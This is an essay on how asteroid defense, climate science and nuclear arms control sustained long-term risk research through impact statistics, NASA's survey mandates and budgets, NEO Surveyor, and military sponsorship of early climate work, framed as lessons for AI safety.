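# How asteroid defense, climate science and nuclear arms control sustained long-term risk work, and what AI safety could use

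## Three communities that studied distant dangers

Planetary defense, climate science and nuclear arms control all deal with dangers that may take decades to do harm, or may never do it. Planetary defense means finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and preparing to deflect them or evacuate people. Climate scientists study, among other things, how carbon dioxide from burning fuel changes the planet's temperature. Arms control experts try to limit nuclear weapons by agreement and make their use less likely. All three fields have relied largely on government money, and for long stretches few people outside them paid much attention.

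### How often asteroids hit

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's orbit. The *Glossary* of NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) formally defines NEOs as asteroids and comets that come within 1.3 astronomical units of the Sun (one unit is about the distance from Earth to the Sun). About 99% of NEOs are asteroids. Astronomers knew of some 42,000 NEOs by July 2026, according to *What are NEOs?*, a page by the Catalina Sky Survey, one of the telescope teams that search for them.

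Small asteroids vastly outnumber large ones because asteroids keep colliding and each breakup leaves many fragments. According to Boslough (2024), a physicist who models asteroid explosions in the atmosphere, an object like the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people arrives about every 50 years on average. The average interval is about 500 years for an explosion like the one over Tunguska in 1908, which blew down trees across more than 2,000 square kilometers, and about 100 million years for an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. For sizes between those last two, *NEOMOD 3* (David Nesvorný and colleagues, 2024) uses telescope surveys, adjusted for the objects they missed, to estimate that there are about 20,000 near-Earth objects wider than 140 meters and 830 wider than a kilometer.

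| Object | Average interval between impacts | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 m (Chelyabinsk) | 50 years | 86% |
| Tunguska | 500 years | 18% |
| Over 140 m | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 |
| Over 1 km | 640,000 years | 1 in 6,400 |
| About 10 km (the dinosaur impact) | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |

The last column assumes that impacts come at random. If they come at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt), which is almost exactly rt when rt is small. For a one-kilometer object, r is 1/640,000, so the chance over 100 years is about 100/640,000, which is 0.0156%, or 1 in 6,400. The range in *NEOMOD 3*, from 570,000 to 660,000 years between impacts, gives a chance between 1 in 5,700 and 1 in 6,600. This is a long-run average. The chance for the coming century is lower because astronomers have already found most of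 the objects that large, and no known NEO has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth.

The search for objects over 140 meters, which can devastate a region, is much less complete. By April 2025 astronomers had found about 45% of the estimated population, a share they call "survey completeness", according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), a report by the agency's internal auditors, the NASA Office of Inspector General. The impact rate is also less certain than it appears in the table. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), Nugent, Andersen and colleagues simulated five million NEOs over 150 years, and three hit Earth. Scaled to the real population, that is one impact every 11,000 years or so, about twice the rate in the table, but one more or one fewer hit would have changed the rate by a third. They also found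 that an impact of this size somewhere on Earth during an average lifetime is more likely than a particular person being struck by lightning. This compares an event anywhere on the planet with one that happens to a single person, and a 140-meter object that came down over open ocean might kill nobody.

Estimates of this rate have changed little. Nugent and colleagues list a 1958 figure of 4.6 in 100,000 per year and a 2021 figure of 4 in 100,000. It has been harder to make the number meaningful to the people who have to pay for telescopes. Clark Chapman and David Morrison published the first quantitative risk assessment in 1994. They assumed that an impact above a certain size, somewhere between half a kilometer and three kilometers, would kill a quarter of humanity. Boslough explains that this works out to an average of a few thousand deaths a year, even though there is no direct evidence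 that an asteroid has ever killed anyone. Nearly all of that average comes from events too rare for anyone to have recorded.

### Why warming took so long to see

Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off the energy as infrared radiation. Water vapor, carbon dioxide and a few other gases absorb much of that radiation and send part of it back down. Carbon dioxide makes up only a few parts in ten thousand of the air, but it affects how heat escapes to space from the thin upper layers of the atmosphere. Adding more carbon dioxide raises the height from which the heat escapes. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the planet warms until the outgoing heat again balances the incoming sunlight.

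The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm Earth by 5 to 6°C, and guessed that this might take three thousand years. Most scientists then dropped the idea for half a century. The American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026) gives several reasons. A laboratory test around 1900 seemed to show that a trace of carbon dioxide already blocked all the infrared it could, and measurements with the crude instruments of the time seemed to show that its absorption overlapped completely with that of water vapor. Both objections treated the atmosphere as one slab and ignored its upper layers. Many scientists also expected the oceans to absorb any excess. Until the geochemist Charles David Keeling began measuring at clean, remote sites in the late 1950s, nobody could tell whether the carbon dioxide level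 was rising, because a nearby factory or even a flock of sheep changed the reading.

Temperature records were no clearer. *The Modern Temperature Trend* (2025), from the American Institute of Physics, recounts that weather experts in the 1960s found temperatures had been falling over the previous couple of decades, and that some scientists in the early 1970s predicted further cooling. According to Legal Planet's *168 Years of Climate Science* (2025), the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded in 1990 that emissions would clearly cause more warming, but that it was not yet certain warming had already begun. Scientists became certain of that only around 2000, a century after Arrhenius.

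### What arms control experts do

Arms control experts deal with a danger that governments create on purpose. Some negotiate treaties, and much of that work is defining terms. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, each heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, and each side had to decide whether it could accept this. Others verify that the other side keeps to its limits, using satellite photographs, seismometers that detect underground tests, exchanged data and visits to bases. Experts also advise their own governments, for example on whether a planned missile would break a treaty or what a rival's offer is worth. The same person may do all of these jobs over a career.

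Nobody can estimate how often nuclear war will happen the way astronomers can for asteroid impacts. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even with a 1% risk of nuclear war every year, the chance of eighty years without one would be about 45%.

### Yearly money for a quiet result

A working life is short compared with most of these intervals. Over a forty-year career, an astronomer has about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing an object over 140 meters hit Earth, and about a 1 in 16,000 chance of seeing a one-kilometer object hit. But in the United States, Congress funds most agencies' research through annual spending laws, so a program with a fifty-year goal has to secure funding about fifty times.

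Successful work also produces little visible evidence of its value. Boslough compares an asteroid survey to looking both ways before crossing the street, since it gives people time to act but does not change whether anything is coming. An excellent survey usually just adds to the list of objects that will miss Earth. A successful treaty prevents a war or an arms buildup, but a skeptic can always reply that it would not have happened anyway.

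Climate science fits this pattern less well because its danger became visible. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the rise in global temperature so far at about 1.1°C. But a researcher who started in the 1950s could spend most of a career without seeing a clear warming signal, and the benefit of cutting emissions is again that some harm does not occur.

American programs face a further complication because Congress creates duties and provides money in separate laws. A mandate, which is a duty the law places on an agency, normally comes in an authorization, while the money comes in a yearly act called an appropriation. An authorization defines what an agency may or must do but "does not provide funding for government activities," according to *Spending on Unauthorized Programs* (Tollestrup, 2016), testimony to the Senate Budget Committee by a Congressional Research Service specialist. The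 House put this separation in its rules in 1837, partly because policy quarrels were holding up spending bills. Different committees now control the two steps, so a lawmaker can vote for a duty without ever having to find the money for it.

Asteroid searches show how far funding can lag behind a mandate. Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across, but as late as 2009 the agency was spending less than $4 million a year on the search, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's official history of the field.

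Congress can also keep funding a program after its authorization expires. Tollestrup reported that the number of laws with expired authorizations of appropriations rose from 45 for the 1988 budget year to 256 for 2016, and that the House almost always waives its rule against funding such programs. But a mandate without an appropriation provides no money for salaries.

### The three fields since the 1950s

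Arms control had treaties and a government agency before anyone ran a serious asteroid search. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg write in NASA's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022) that people largely ignored asteroids and comets until the late 20th century. Climate science fell in between, with a growing record of carbon dioxide measurements but, for decades, no settled place in government. The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) describes the U.S. programs that funded this record as "disorganized, underfunded, and politically fragile".

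| | Asteroids | Climate | Nuclear arms control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1958: Ernst Öpik estimates an impact rate close to today's figure | 1958: Keeling starts continuous measurements at Mauna Loa, Hawaii | 1957: scientists from both Cold War blocs hold the first Pugwash conference |
| 1960s | No major search yet | 1965: a US presidential science panel endorses decades of carbon dioxide monitoring | 1961: the US founds its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency; 1963: the first treaty limiting nuclear tests |
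| 1970s | 1973: NASA funds the first major search | 1976: Keeling's group demonstrates the long-term rise | 1972: the US and the Soviet Union agree on limits for long-range missiles and missile defenses |
| 1980s | 1980: Luis Alvarez and colleagues link the dinosaurs' extinction to an impact | 1988: the IPCC meets for the first time | 1987: the superpowers ban a whole class of missiles |
| 1990s | 1998: NASA sets out to find 90% of NEOs over 1 km | 1990: first IPCC report | 1991: START I cuts long-range arsenals; 1999: the US closes its arms control agency |
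| 2000s | 2005: Congress extends the goal to 140 m | 2007: the IPCC calls warming unequivocal | 2002: the US leaves the treaty on missile defenses |
| 2010s | 2013: Chelyabinsk; 2016: NASA opens a planetary defense office | 2015: Paris Agreement | 2010: New START; 2019: the 1987 missile ban collapses |
| 2020s | 2022: a NASA spacecraft shifts an asteroid's orbit | January 2026: the US leaves the Paris Agreement for the second time | February 2026: New START expires |

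The 2005 asteroid search is still unfinished. NEO Surveyor, the space telescope meant to complete it, was still in development when NASA (2026) announced in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready. Its launch deadline is June 2028.

### Why failures have to count

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades, and an effort built for a short emergency might not survive a long wait. Some strategists in AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, therefore study the histories of asteroid defense, climate science and nuclear arms control, which have been through long waits and left records of what kept them going.

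Those records are lopsided, though, because archives, retired directors and official histories come mostly from communities that lasted. In a hypothetical example, fifty research programs start work on distant dangers, forty with a loyal supporter in Congress and ten without. Eight of the forty survive, and two of the ten. A historian who visits only the survivors will find that eight out of ten had a supporter, and may well conclude that supporters keep programs alive. But one program in five survived with or without a supporter. To see this, the historian would also have to count the programs that closed, including the thirty-two that had a supporter.

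The failures have to count too, including those inside fields that survived. A large one in climate science began in 1938, when Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who apparently did meteorology as a hobby, argued that carbon dioxide was rising and warming the planet. He was right about the mechanism but had almost no allies, and no research community formed around him. According to the American Institute of Physics history, his critics "were reasoning well enough" given what anyone then knew, and the revival of the 1950s came almost by chance. American arms controllers lost an agency after 38 years. Asteroid surveyors had a clear legal target for 2020 and by 2025 had found about half of what it required. Three fields are too few to calculate a survival rate, so the evidence has to come from particular episodes. The relevant evidence is whether money or people followed when a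 community tried something, and whether another community tried the same thing and got nothing.

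## Numerical survey goals and asteroid funding

Congress's 2005 asteroid law gave NASA both a general duty and a numerical goal. The law declares that the country's welfare and security require NASA to use its skills to detect, track and catalog near-Earth objects. An agency with one small telescope could plausibly claim to be doing that. The law also set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. Anyone with a list of discoveries and an estimate of the total can check whether NASA met that goal.

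A numerical goal might also help to secure money, because it binds the agency and lets everyone see how far behind it is, which could attract funds. Asteroid searchers met the earlier of two such goals about two years late, on a tiny budget. They missed the 2005 goal badly, and much of the money that eventually came paid for something else.

### The telescopes that NASA never built

In March 1989 an asteroid roughly half a kilometer wide passed Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon, and astronomers noticed it only afterward. A society of aerospace engineers raised the matter with Congress, which in 1990 told NASA to study how to find such asteroids and how to keep one from hitting Earth.

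In their 1992 report, the scientists who studied the search proposed a "Spaceguard Survey", named after a program in an Arthur C. Clarke novel, to find objects over one kilometer across, which could do damage worldwide. At the distances they wanted to search, a telescope needs a mirror about two meters wide to see such an object, so they asked for six new telescopes with 2.5-meter mirrors. NASA never built the network, which would have cost about $50 million, plus $10 million to $15 million a year to run, according to *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history by NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast.

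The idea of a target outlasted the plan for the telescopes. In 1994, the year that fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, the House science committee asked NASA for a plan to find the one-kilometer objects within ten years. A NASA working group proposed a plan that would find 60% to 70% of them. In 1998 the target became 90% in ten years. Sources disagree about who set it. The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*, which outside scientists wrote at the request of Congress in 2009, says that Congress ordered the search. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2007) presents the figure as the goal of a survey that NASA itself set up.

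The survey goal came with little money. NASA was spending about $1 million a year on the asteroid search in 1997. House appropriators provided $1.6 million for 1999, and NASA awarded multiyear grants. According to the National Research Council, later spending bills did not include the item, and NASA had to pay the astronomers out of other programs.

The astronomers fitted electronic detectors to old, little-used telescopes, some of them military. They reached the 90% goal late, around the end of 2010. NASA's planned budget for the search was still only $4.1 million a year in 2007, which would come to $41 million over ten years. Experts had estimated that building the Spaceguard network and running it for ten years would cost $150 million to $200 million. The NASA figure somewhat understates the cost of the search because the Air Force paid for part of the work, but the search still cost a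 fraction of the experts' estimate.

### A harder goal and no new money

In 2002 Edward Weiler, then head of space science at NASA, testified to Congress that astronomers had found over 600 of roughly 1,000 large objects and were ahead of schedule. He thought it was too early to search for smaller ones, and said NASA should not take part in any ground-based search for them because it was mainly an agency for space missions. A scientific study the following year still recommended a new goal, since the old one was nearly complete.

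The bill that became the 2005 goal is named after George Brown, a former chairman of the House science committee. The committee's report on the bill, *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), describes a more ambitious version, with a threshold of 100 meters and permission to spend $20 million in each of the first two years. The committee also certified that the bill contained "no unfunded mandates". The term covers costs that Congress imposes on states, tribes and private companies, so it did not apply to a duty that NASA could not afford.

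The final law raised the threshold to 140 meters but specified no funding. The new goal was still far harder than the old one, and refitted old telescopes could not meet it. The light an asteroid reflects depends on its area, so at the same distance a 140-meter object is about 50 times fainter than a one-kilometer object with a similar surface.

Congress had asked NASA to recommend a way to conduct the search and propose a budget, but NASA's March 2007 report did neither. The agency wrote that it "cannot initiate a new program at this time" because of budget constraints, and that it would look for chances to share other agencies' telescopes. NASA estimated that two planned observatories could complete 83% of the search by 2020. One of them, now the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, released its first images in 2025.

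Two years later the National Research Council found that the White House had not requested new money for the goal and Congress had not provided any. It concluded that the existing surveys could not meet the deadline, then eleven years away.

### How to measure a share of an unknown total

Survey completeness is the number of asteroids found divided by the total number that exist, and nobody can count that total directly. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, NASA counts the asteroids in a portion of the sky and estimates the total from that count.

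Astronomers can make such an estimate by checking what share of the objects a telescope detects are already on the list. Suppose a survey detects 1,000 objects over 140 meters and 450 of them are already known. If the sample is representative, the list is 45% complete. With 11,373 objects on the list, the total would be 11,373 ÷ 0.45, or about 25,300.

Survey samples are always somewhat biased toward asteroids whose orbits make them easy to see. Astronomers keep finding those asteroids again, so the list looks more complete than it is. Modelers correct for this by simulating the survey. If a telescope would have detected only one in ten objects of a certain size and orbit, they count each one it did detect as ten.

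NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 11,373 known asteroids over 140 meters, with an estimated 14,000 still to find, which makes the survey 45% complete. With the *NEOMOD 3* estimate of 20,000 in total, it would be 57% complete. This comparison is rough because most telescopes measure brightness rather than size, so a different assumption about how dark asteroids are changes both the number of known asteroids counted as over 140 meters and the estimated total. That is probably also why NASA lists 874 known asteroids over a kilometer, while *NEOMOD 3* estimates that only 830 exist.

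Estimates of the total also change over time. By December 2006, astronomers had found 701 of an estimated 1,100 large objects, or 64%. If the total was about 924, as NASA's 2025 figures imply, they had already found 76%. Even officials at the same agency sometimes use different figures. Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defense officer, told a conference in February 2026 that NASA had located about 40% of some 25,000 objects, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

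A survey's progress also depends on the size range it covers, because smaller objects are more numerous and harder to see. Sky at Night Magazine's *We've now found 40,000 asteroids that could pose a threat to Earth* reports that only about 30% of objects between 100 and 300 meters have been found. If Congress had kept the original 100-meter threshold, NASA would be further from its goal today with the same telescopes.

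### When the search might finish

Completeness rose from 24% in September 2014 to 45% in April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. That is about 2 percentage points a year, or roughly 500 objects a year from a population of about 25,400. At that rate, astronomers would take 23 years, until about 2048, to find the 11,500 or so more objects needed to reach 90%.

The last objects will be harder to find than the first, though. If astronomers find a fixed share of the remaining objects each year instead of a fixed number, the undiscovered share shrinks as e^(−kt). It fell from 76% to 55% in 10.6 years, so k = ln(76/55) ÷ 10.6, or about 0.031 per year. Getting from 55% down to 10% would take ln(55/10) ÷ 0.031, or about 56 years, until around 2081.

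That is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes no better equipment. Astronomers have repeatedly replaced their telescopes with stronger ones, and Rubin should add many discoveries. The biggest improvement should come from NEO Surveyor, which will detect asteroids by their heat and so can find dark ones that reflect little sunlight. It can also search closer to the Sun's direction than ground-based telescopes can. NASA aims for 90% completeness within 12 years of operation. If NEO Surveyor launches in June 2028, it would meet that goal by 2040, twenty years after the legal deadline.

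### Whether the number brought the money

Casey Dreier, chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, a space exploration advocacy group, compiled the best public record of the budget in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). Its yearly figures are below, in millions of dollars. The DART column shows how much went to the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, a mission to practice deflecting an asteroid.

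| Budget year | White House request | Actual | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.1 | 3.3 | |
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |
| 2020 | 150 | 160 (House proposal) | 72.4 |

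This history is evidence against the claim that a numerical goal binds an agency. NASA declined to start the program, did not provide the budget proposal Congress had asked for, and kept the search budget roughly the same. Congress did not punish it for any of this. After the 2020 deadline passed, Congress imposed a very mild penalty, requiring NASA to report every year until it reaches 90%.

The numerical goal did bind the engineers. GAO's *NASA* (2026), a yearly review of the agency's largest projects by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, traces NEO Surveyor's requirement directly to the 2005 law. Many of NASA's other science missions trace theirs to priority lists that scientists draw up every ten years. Because the law set the goal, NEO Surveyor's designers did not have to argue about which asteroids mattered.

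Because the target was numerical, outside scientists could say in 2009 that NASA would miss it, and auditors could measure the shortfall in 2025. Neither group could have been as precise about a failure to meet the general duty.

It is harder to judge whether a visible shortfall attracts money. For five years it did not. In early 2010, the White House requested $20.8 million for the 2011 budget year, more than five times its previous request. The National Research Council had just published its final report, which gave examples of what NASA could achieve at higher budgets. Congress had commissioned that study largely because of the search goal, so the goal could plausibly have led to the increase through the report. But Dreier explains the increase differently.

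### Astronauts and a laboratory in Maryland

Dreier points out that the arguments for finding asteroids were the same in 2010 as in 2005, so they cannot explain the timing of the funding. The human spaceflight program, however, had changed. In 2009 a White House review found NASA's plan to return to the Moon unsustainable and suggested an asteroid as one place astronauts could visit instead. The next budget request canceled the Moon program and justified the extra search money partly on the ground that asteroids "may be destinations and resources" for exploration.

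It happened again three years later, when NASA proposed to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study and first had to find a suitable one. The White House doubled its request for the search, to $40.5 million, and cited the retrieval mission as a reason. According to Dreier, the White House had settled on that amount before the Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013, so the explosion did not cause the increase.

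He attributes the next jump in funding to the needs of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which was finishing a solar probe in 2017 and had no other planetary mission of its own to manage. Congress began funding DART, which the laboratory runs, before NASA had formally proposed it.

DART launched in November 2021 and hit Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, in September 2022 at about 14,000 miles per hour. Astronomers on Earth timed the moon's orbit and found it had become about half an hour shorter. It was the first time anyone had deliberately changed the path of an object in space in this way. But DART did nothing for the goal of finding asteroids, and it accounted for $82 million of the $97 million increase in the planetary defense budget between 2017 and 2019. In 2018 the money left for observations fell from $43.9 million to $35 million, even though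 the total budget rose from $60 million to $76 million.

Dreier's case is strongest on the astronauts, because the budget documents give that reason. But they also cite the National Research Council, so they do not show which reason mattered more. His explanation of DART relies on timing, and he says only that the interest in Congress "likely stemmed" from the laboratory's situation.

NASA dropped the asteroid retrieval mission in 2017. If astronauts had been the only reason for the search money, it should have largely disappeared. Funding dipped in 2018, but observations received $59 million in 2019. Human spaceflight may have gotten the budget raised, and the unfinished survey goal may have given NASA a reason not to lower it again. That would fit both Dreier's dates and the lack of a collapse after the mission ended, but one budget line over a few years is weak evidence.

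### NEO Surveyor

NEO Surveyor began as NEOCam, an infrared telescope that its designers entered in a NASA competition for planetary science missions, but NASA did not select it. These competitions reward discoveries about the solar system, which puts a telescope that mainly catalogs hazards at a disadvantage. The NASA Office of Inspector General cites several groups of scientists who saw such a bias, including one that linked it to the telescope's difficulties.

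The numerical goal also offered another route to funding. In 2019, NASA announced that it would pursue an asteroid-hunting telescope as a planetary defense mission, outside the science competition. Officials predicted that the telescope would meet the 2005 goal 15 years sooner than ground-based telescopes. In 2020, the auditors recommended that NASA ask for money to complete the search the law required, and NASA agreed.

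Agreement did not produce steady funding. NASA gave the project less than it had requested for 2021. In August 2022 Congress directed NASA by law to prioritize the telescope, but funding again fell short. For the budget year that began two months later, the project received $90 million, about half of the $174.2 million that NASA had projected it would need.

| | May 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
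| Cost over the whole mission | $896 million to $991 million | $1,595 million |
| Launch | February to June 2026 | No later than June 2028 |

Other reports put the new price at $1.2 billion for development alone. Gizmodo's *NASA’s Next Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Will Launch Later and Cost More Than Expected* compares this with an earlier high estimate of $600 million. The auditors blame funding constraints for the increase. When money is short, engineers postpone work, teams stay on the payroll longer, and NASA has to renegotiate contracts. Renegotiating two major subcontracts added $136 million. The survey goal did not bring in money on time, and the funding shortfall made the telescope more expensive.

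Since the end of 2022 the project has kept to its revised cost and launch deadline, though with little to spare. GAO reported in July 2026 that NASA had moved $35 million forward from 2026 to 2025 to top up the project's reserves. Problems with the detectors had forced extra tests and a replacement. A new test chamber needed extra cleaning and then had trouble cooling components. The project team had also found it might need three observations of an object instead of two to track its orbit well enough.

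NASA was aiming to launch the spacecraft no earlier than September 2027, about nine months before the deadline (NASA, *Near-Earth Object Surveyor*, 2026). In late October 2026, technicians at BAE Systems, which is building the spacecraft, were inspecting the finished sunshade (NASA, *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*, 2026).

The hardest political test came in 2025, when the White House proposed canceling 19 of NASA's 36 major projects and cutting planetary science by about a third compared with 2024. It still asked for $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, and Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee backed at least $283.7 million for the following year.

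The money NASA had already spent probably doesn't explain why the White House request kept NEO Surveyor, because the same request would have ended OSIRIS-APEX, a working spacecraft on its way to study Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. OSIRIS-APEX has obvious value for planetary defense and had already been in space for years, but no law set a numerical goal for it to meet. Two missions are too few to show that a legal goal made the difference, and NEO Surveyor has other advantages, including contractors in several states and public support. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans said monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA.

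The survey goal probably did keep the mission alive, mainly between the lost competition and 2022. During those years the telescope had not been selected on scientific merit, and cancelling it would have wasted little hardware, but its supporters could point to a task that Congress had set and NASA had not done. NASA still did not firmly commit to building the telescope until 2022, 17 years after the law.

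The protection may not extend to the rest of the search. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows planetary defense funding falling from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, as spending on the NEO Surveyor telescope drops. The rest of planetary defense would get about $44 million that year. The search had $40.5 million in 2014, before a decade of inflation. The observatories that follow up new discoveries will also have far more objects to track.

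## Research supported by sponsors with other aims

Astronomers found 90% of the one-kilometer asteroids on a few million dollars a year, with help that did not appear in NASA's budget. Their most productive telescopes came from an Air Force program for tracking satellites. The Air Force was a sponsor with other aims, meaning a funder or equipment owner whose purpose differs from the risk work it makes possible. Climate scientists relied on such sponsors even more in the 1950s, when hardly anyone would fund research on global warming itself.

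Researchers can get money, equipment or data from sponsors with other aims. Navy funding for infrared research also supported the physicist Gilbert Plass as he worked out the greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide. Astronomers search for asteroids with a satellite-tracking telescope. In 1955 oceanographers used data from an underwater nuclear test to learn how slowly seawater mixes. None of them had to convince the sponsor that a distant danger mattered, which is a great help to a field that most people ignore. But a sponsor that never cared about the danger has no reason to keep helping once its own needs change.

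### What the sponsors of climate research wanted

Hardly any institution paid specifically for research on climate change in the first half of the 20th century, according to historian Spencer Weart's *Government* (American Institute of Physics, 2026). The U.S. Weather Bureau collected a huge number of observations but used them for daily forecasts. In 1953 a government committee reported that the bureau's modest prewar research had suffered a "slow, almost lingering death."

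In 1945 the Navy decided to fund basic research, which it did through its Office of Naval Research, and the other armed services soon followed. Radar and the atomic bomb had convinced some officers that the military would need scientists in a future emergency, so these officers were willing to support good scientists whatever they chose to study. The services also had practical questions about the sea and the air.

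| Sponsor | What it wanted | What climate researchers got |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research | Knowledge of the ocean for submarine warfare and waste disposal; infrared data for weapons | Ocean chemistry; better calculations of the greenhouse effect |
| Atomic Energy Commission | To know where fallout and reactor waste would go | Carbon-14 measurements; data on ocean mixing |
| Air Force | Weather forecasts; sensitive measurements of radioactivity | Computer models; methods for radiocarbon dating; evidence that climate can change quickly |
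| Weather Bureau | Daily forecasts | Computer models; part of the cost of an observatory on Mauna Loa |
| Navy units in Antarctica | Practice in case they ever had to fight there | Bases from which to measure clean air and study ice sheets |

None of these sponsors was trying to find out whether carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Pentagon officers were interested in signs that the Arctic was warming because their missile submarines operated under the ice, but they saw the warming as a natural change to monitor. They expected any effect of carbon dioxide to take centuries, if it came at all.

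The Navy was funding a group at Johns Hopkins University that measured how pressure and temperature affect the absorption of infrared radiation, which mattered for heat-seeking missiles. Plass did theoretical calculations alongside this group. He had come across the question of carbon dioxide's effect on climate in his general reading, and he worked on it as a sideline. He continued on a computer at the University of Michigan, again with Navy money, and wrote up the results in the evenings after moving to a weapons job at Lockheed. His calculations were crucial in reviving the greenhouse theory, which most scientists had dropped half a century earlier.

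The other big objection to the theory was that the oceans would absorb the extra carbon dioxide. The American Institute of Physics' *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (2021) traces how Roger Revelle, who ran the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, came to doubt this. He needed to know how much of the gas surface water takes up, and how fast that water mixes with the deep ocean.

Cosmic rays constantly create carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the air. It decays over thousands of years, so coal and oil contain none. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess found that recent wood contained slightly less carbon-14 than it should, which meant that carbon from fossil fuels was mixing into the air. Measuring carbon-14 in seawater also shows roughly how long the water has been away from the surface. A university and an archeology foundation had paid for most of the early work on carbon-14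 dating, but an Air Force contract had helped develop ways to count very faint radioactivity. The Air Force probably wanted these to detect residues of Soviet bomb tests.

A nuclear weapons test also supplied data on how the ocean mixes. In May 1955 the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission exploded a nuclear depth bomb a few thousand feet underwater. Revelle's team found that the residue had spread over a hundred square kilometers in a sheet only a meter thick. The ocean's layers were hardly mixing, so anything that entered the upper layer, including carbon dioxide, might stay there for years.

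Revelle then worked out that when seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, a chain of reactions shifts the balance among the dissolved carbon compounds and drives some of the gas back out. He calculated that if the carbon dioxide in the air rises by 10%, the carbon dissolved in surface water needs to rise by only about 1% before the two are in balance again. He realized this so late that he attached the key paragraph to his draft with tape. In the rest of the 1957 paper, he and Suess still mostly assumed that the oceans were absorbing the gas. Two scientists in Stockholm explained the mechanism clearly two years later.

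The sponsors knew about some of this work but had other reasons to pay for it. In a 1956 progress report to the Navy, Revelle mentioned carbon dioxide in connection with how fast the ocean turns over, and added that a colleague had spent most of the spring on radioactive waste disposal. Ernest Anderson, who did similar research at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, justified his trips to see Revelle's group by citing its interest in waste disposal. Anderson's collaborator James Arnold got money from the Army's ordnance office without mentioning ordnance in his proposal or reports.

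The American Institute of Physics concludes that the military had "bought an answer to a question it had never thought to ask". This is hard to turn into a strategy, though. The armed forces paid for much of geophysics, and a history of climate science naturally covers the projects that turned out to matter for climate. Plentiful money with few conditions let some scientists pursue a neglected question, but a scientist starting with that question could not have counted on finding a military use for it.

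### From weather forecasts to climate models

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how air, heat and moisture move around the planet. The first ones grew out of weather forecasting, which used a method developed before computers existed. The Norwegian meteorologist Vilhelm Bjerknes argued early in the 20th century that forecasters could calculate the weather from seven physical equations. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, published a way to do it. He divided the map into cells, gave each a pressure, temperature and wind, and used the differences between neighboring cells to calculate how those values would change over a short time. The results became the starting point for the next step.

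Suppose wind blows into a cell at 10 meters per second from another cell, whose center is 700 kilometers away and whose air is 7°C colder. The temperature then changes by 1°C per 100 kilometers along the wind. In three hours the air moves 108 kilometers, so the first cell cools by about 1.1°C if nothing else affects it. A forecast repeats calculations like this for every quantity in every cell. Richardson took six weeks to calculate eight hours of European weather by hand, while serving as an ambulance driver in the First World War, and got pressures far higher than any ever observed. Meteorologists gave up on the method, according to the American Institute of Physics.

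John von Neumann, a Princeton mathematician who used early computers to simulate nuclear explosions, revived numerical weather prediction in 1946. Explosions and weather both involve fluid flow, so similar methods work for each. According to *A Brief History of Atmospheric General Circulation Modeling* (Edwards, 2000), von Neumann also hoped that models would lead to weather control, which the United States might use to ruin Soviet harvests with a drought. The Weather Bureau, the Navy and the Air Force gave him grants for a group of meteorologists led by Jule Charney.

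Charney simplified the equations to exclude sound waves, which had helped to spoil Richardson's forecast. This also greatly reduced the computing needed. Such a calculation becomes unstable if a wave can cross more than about one grid cell in a single time step, and sound crosses a 700-kilometer cell in about 34 minutes. Weather moves much more slowly, so without sound waves Charney's group could use three-hour steps. In 1950 they ran the first computer forecasts, using 270 points over North America. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours, largely because the team had to print and sort punched cards between steps.

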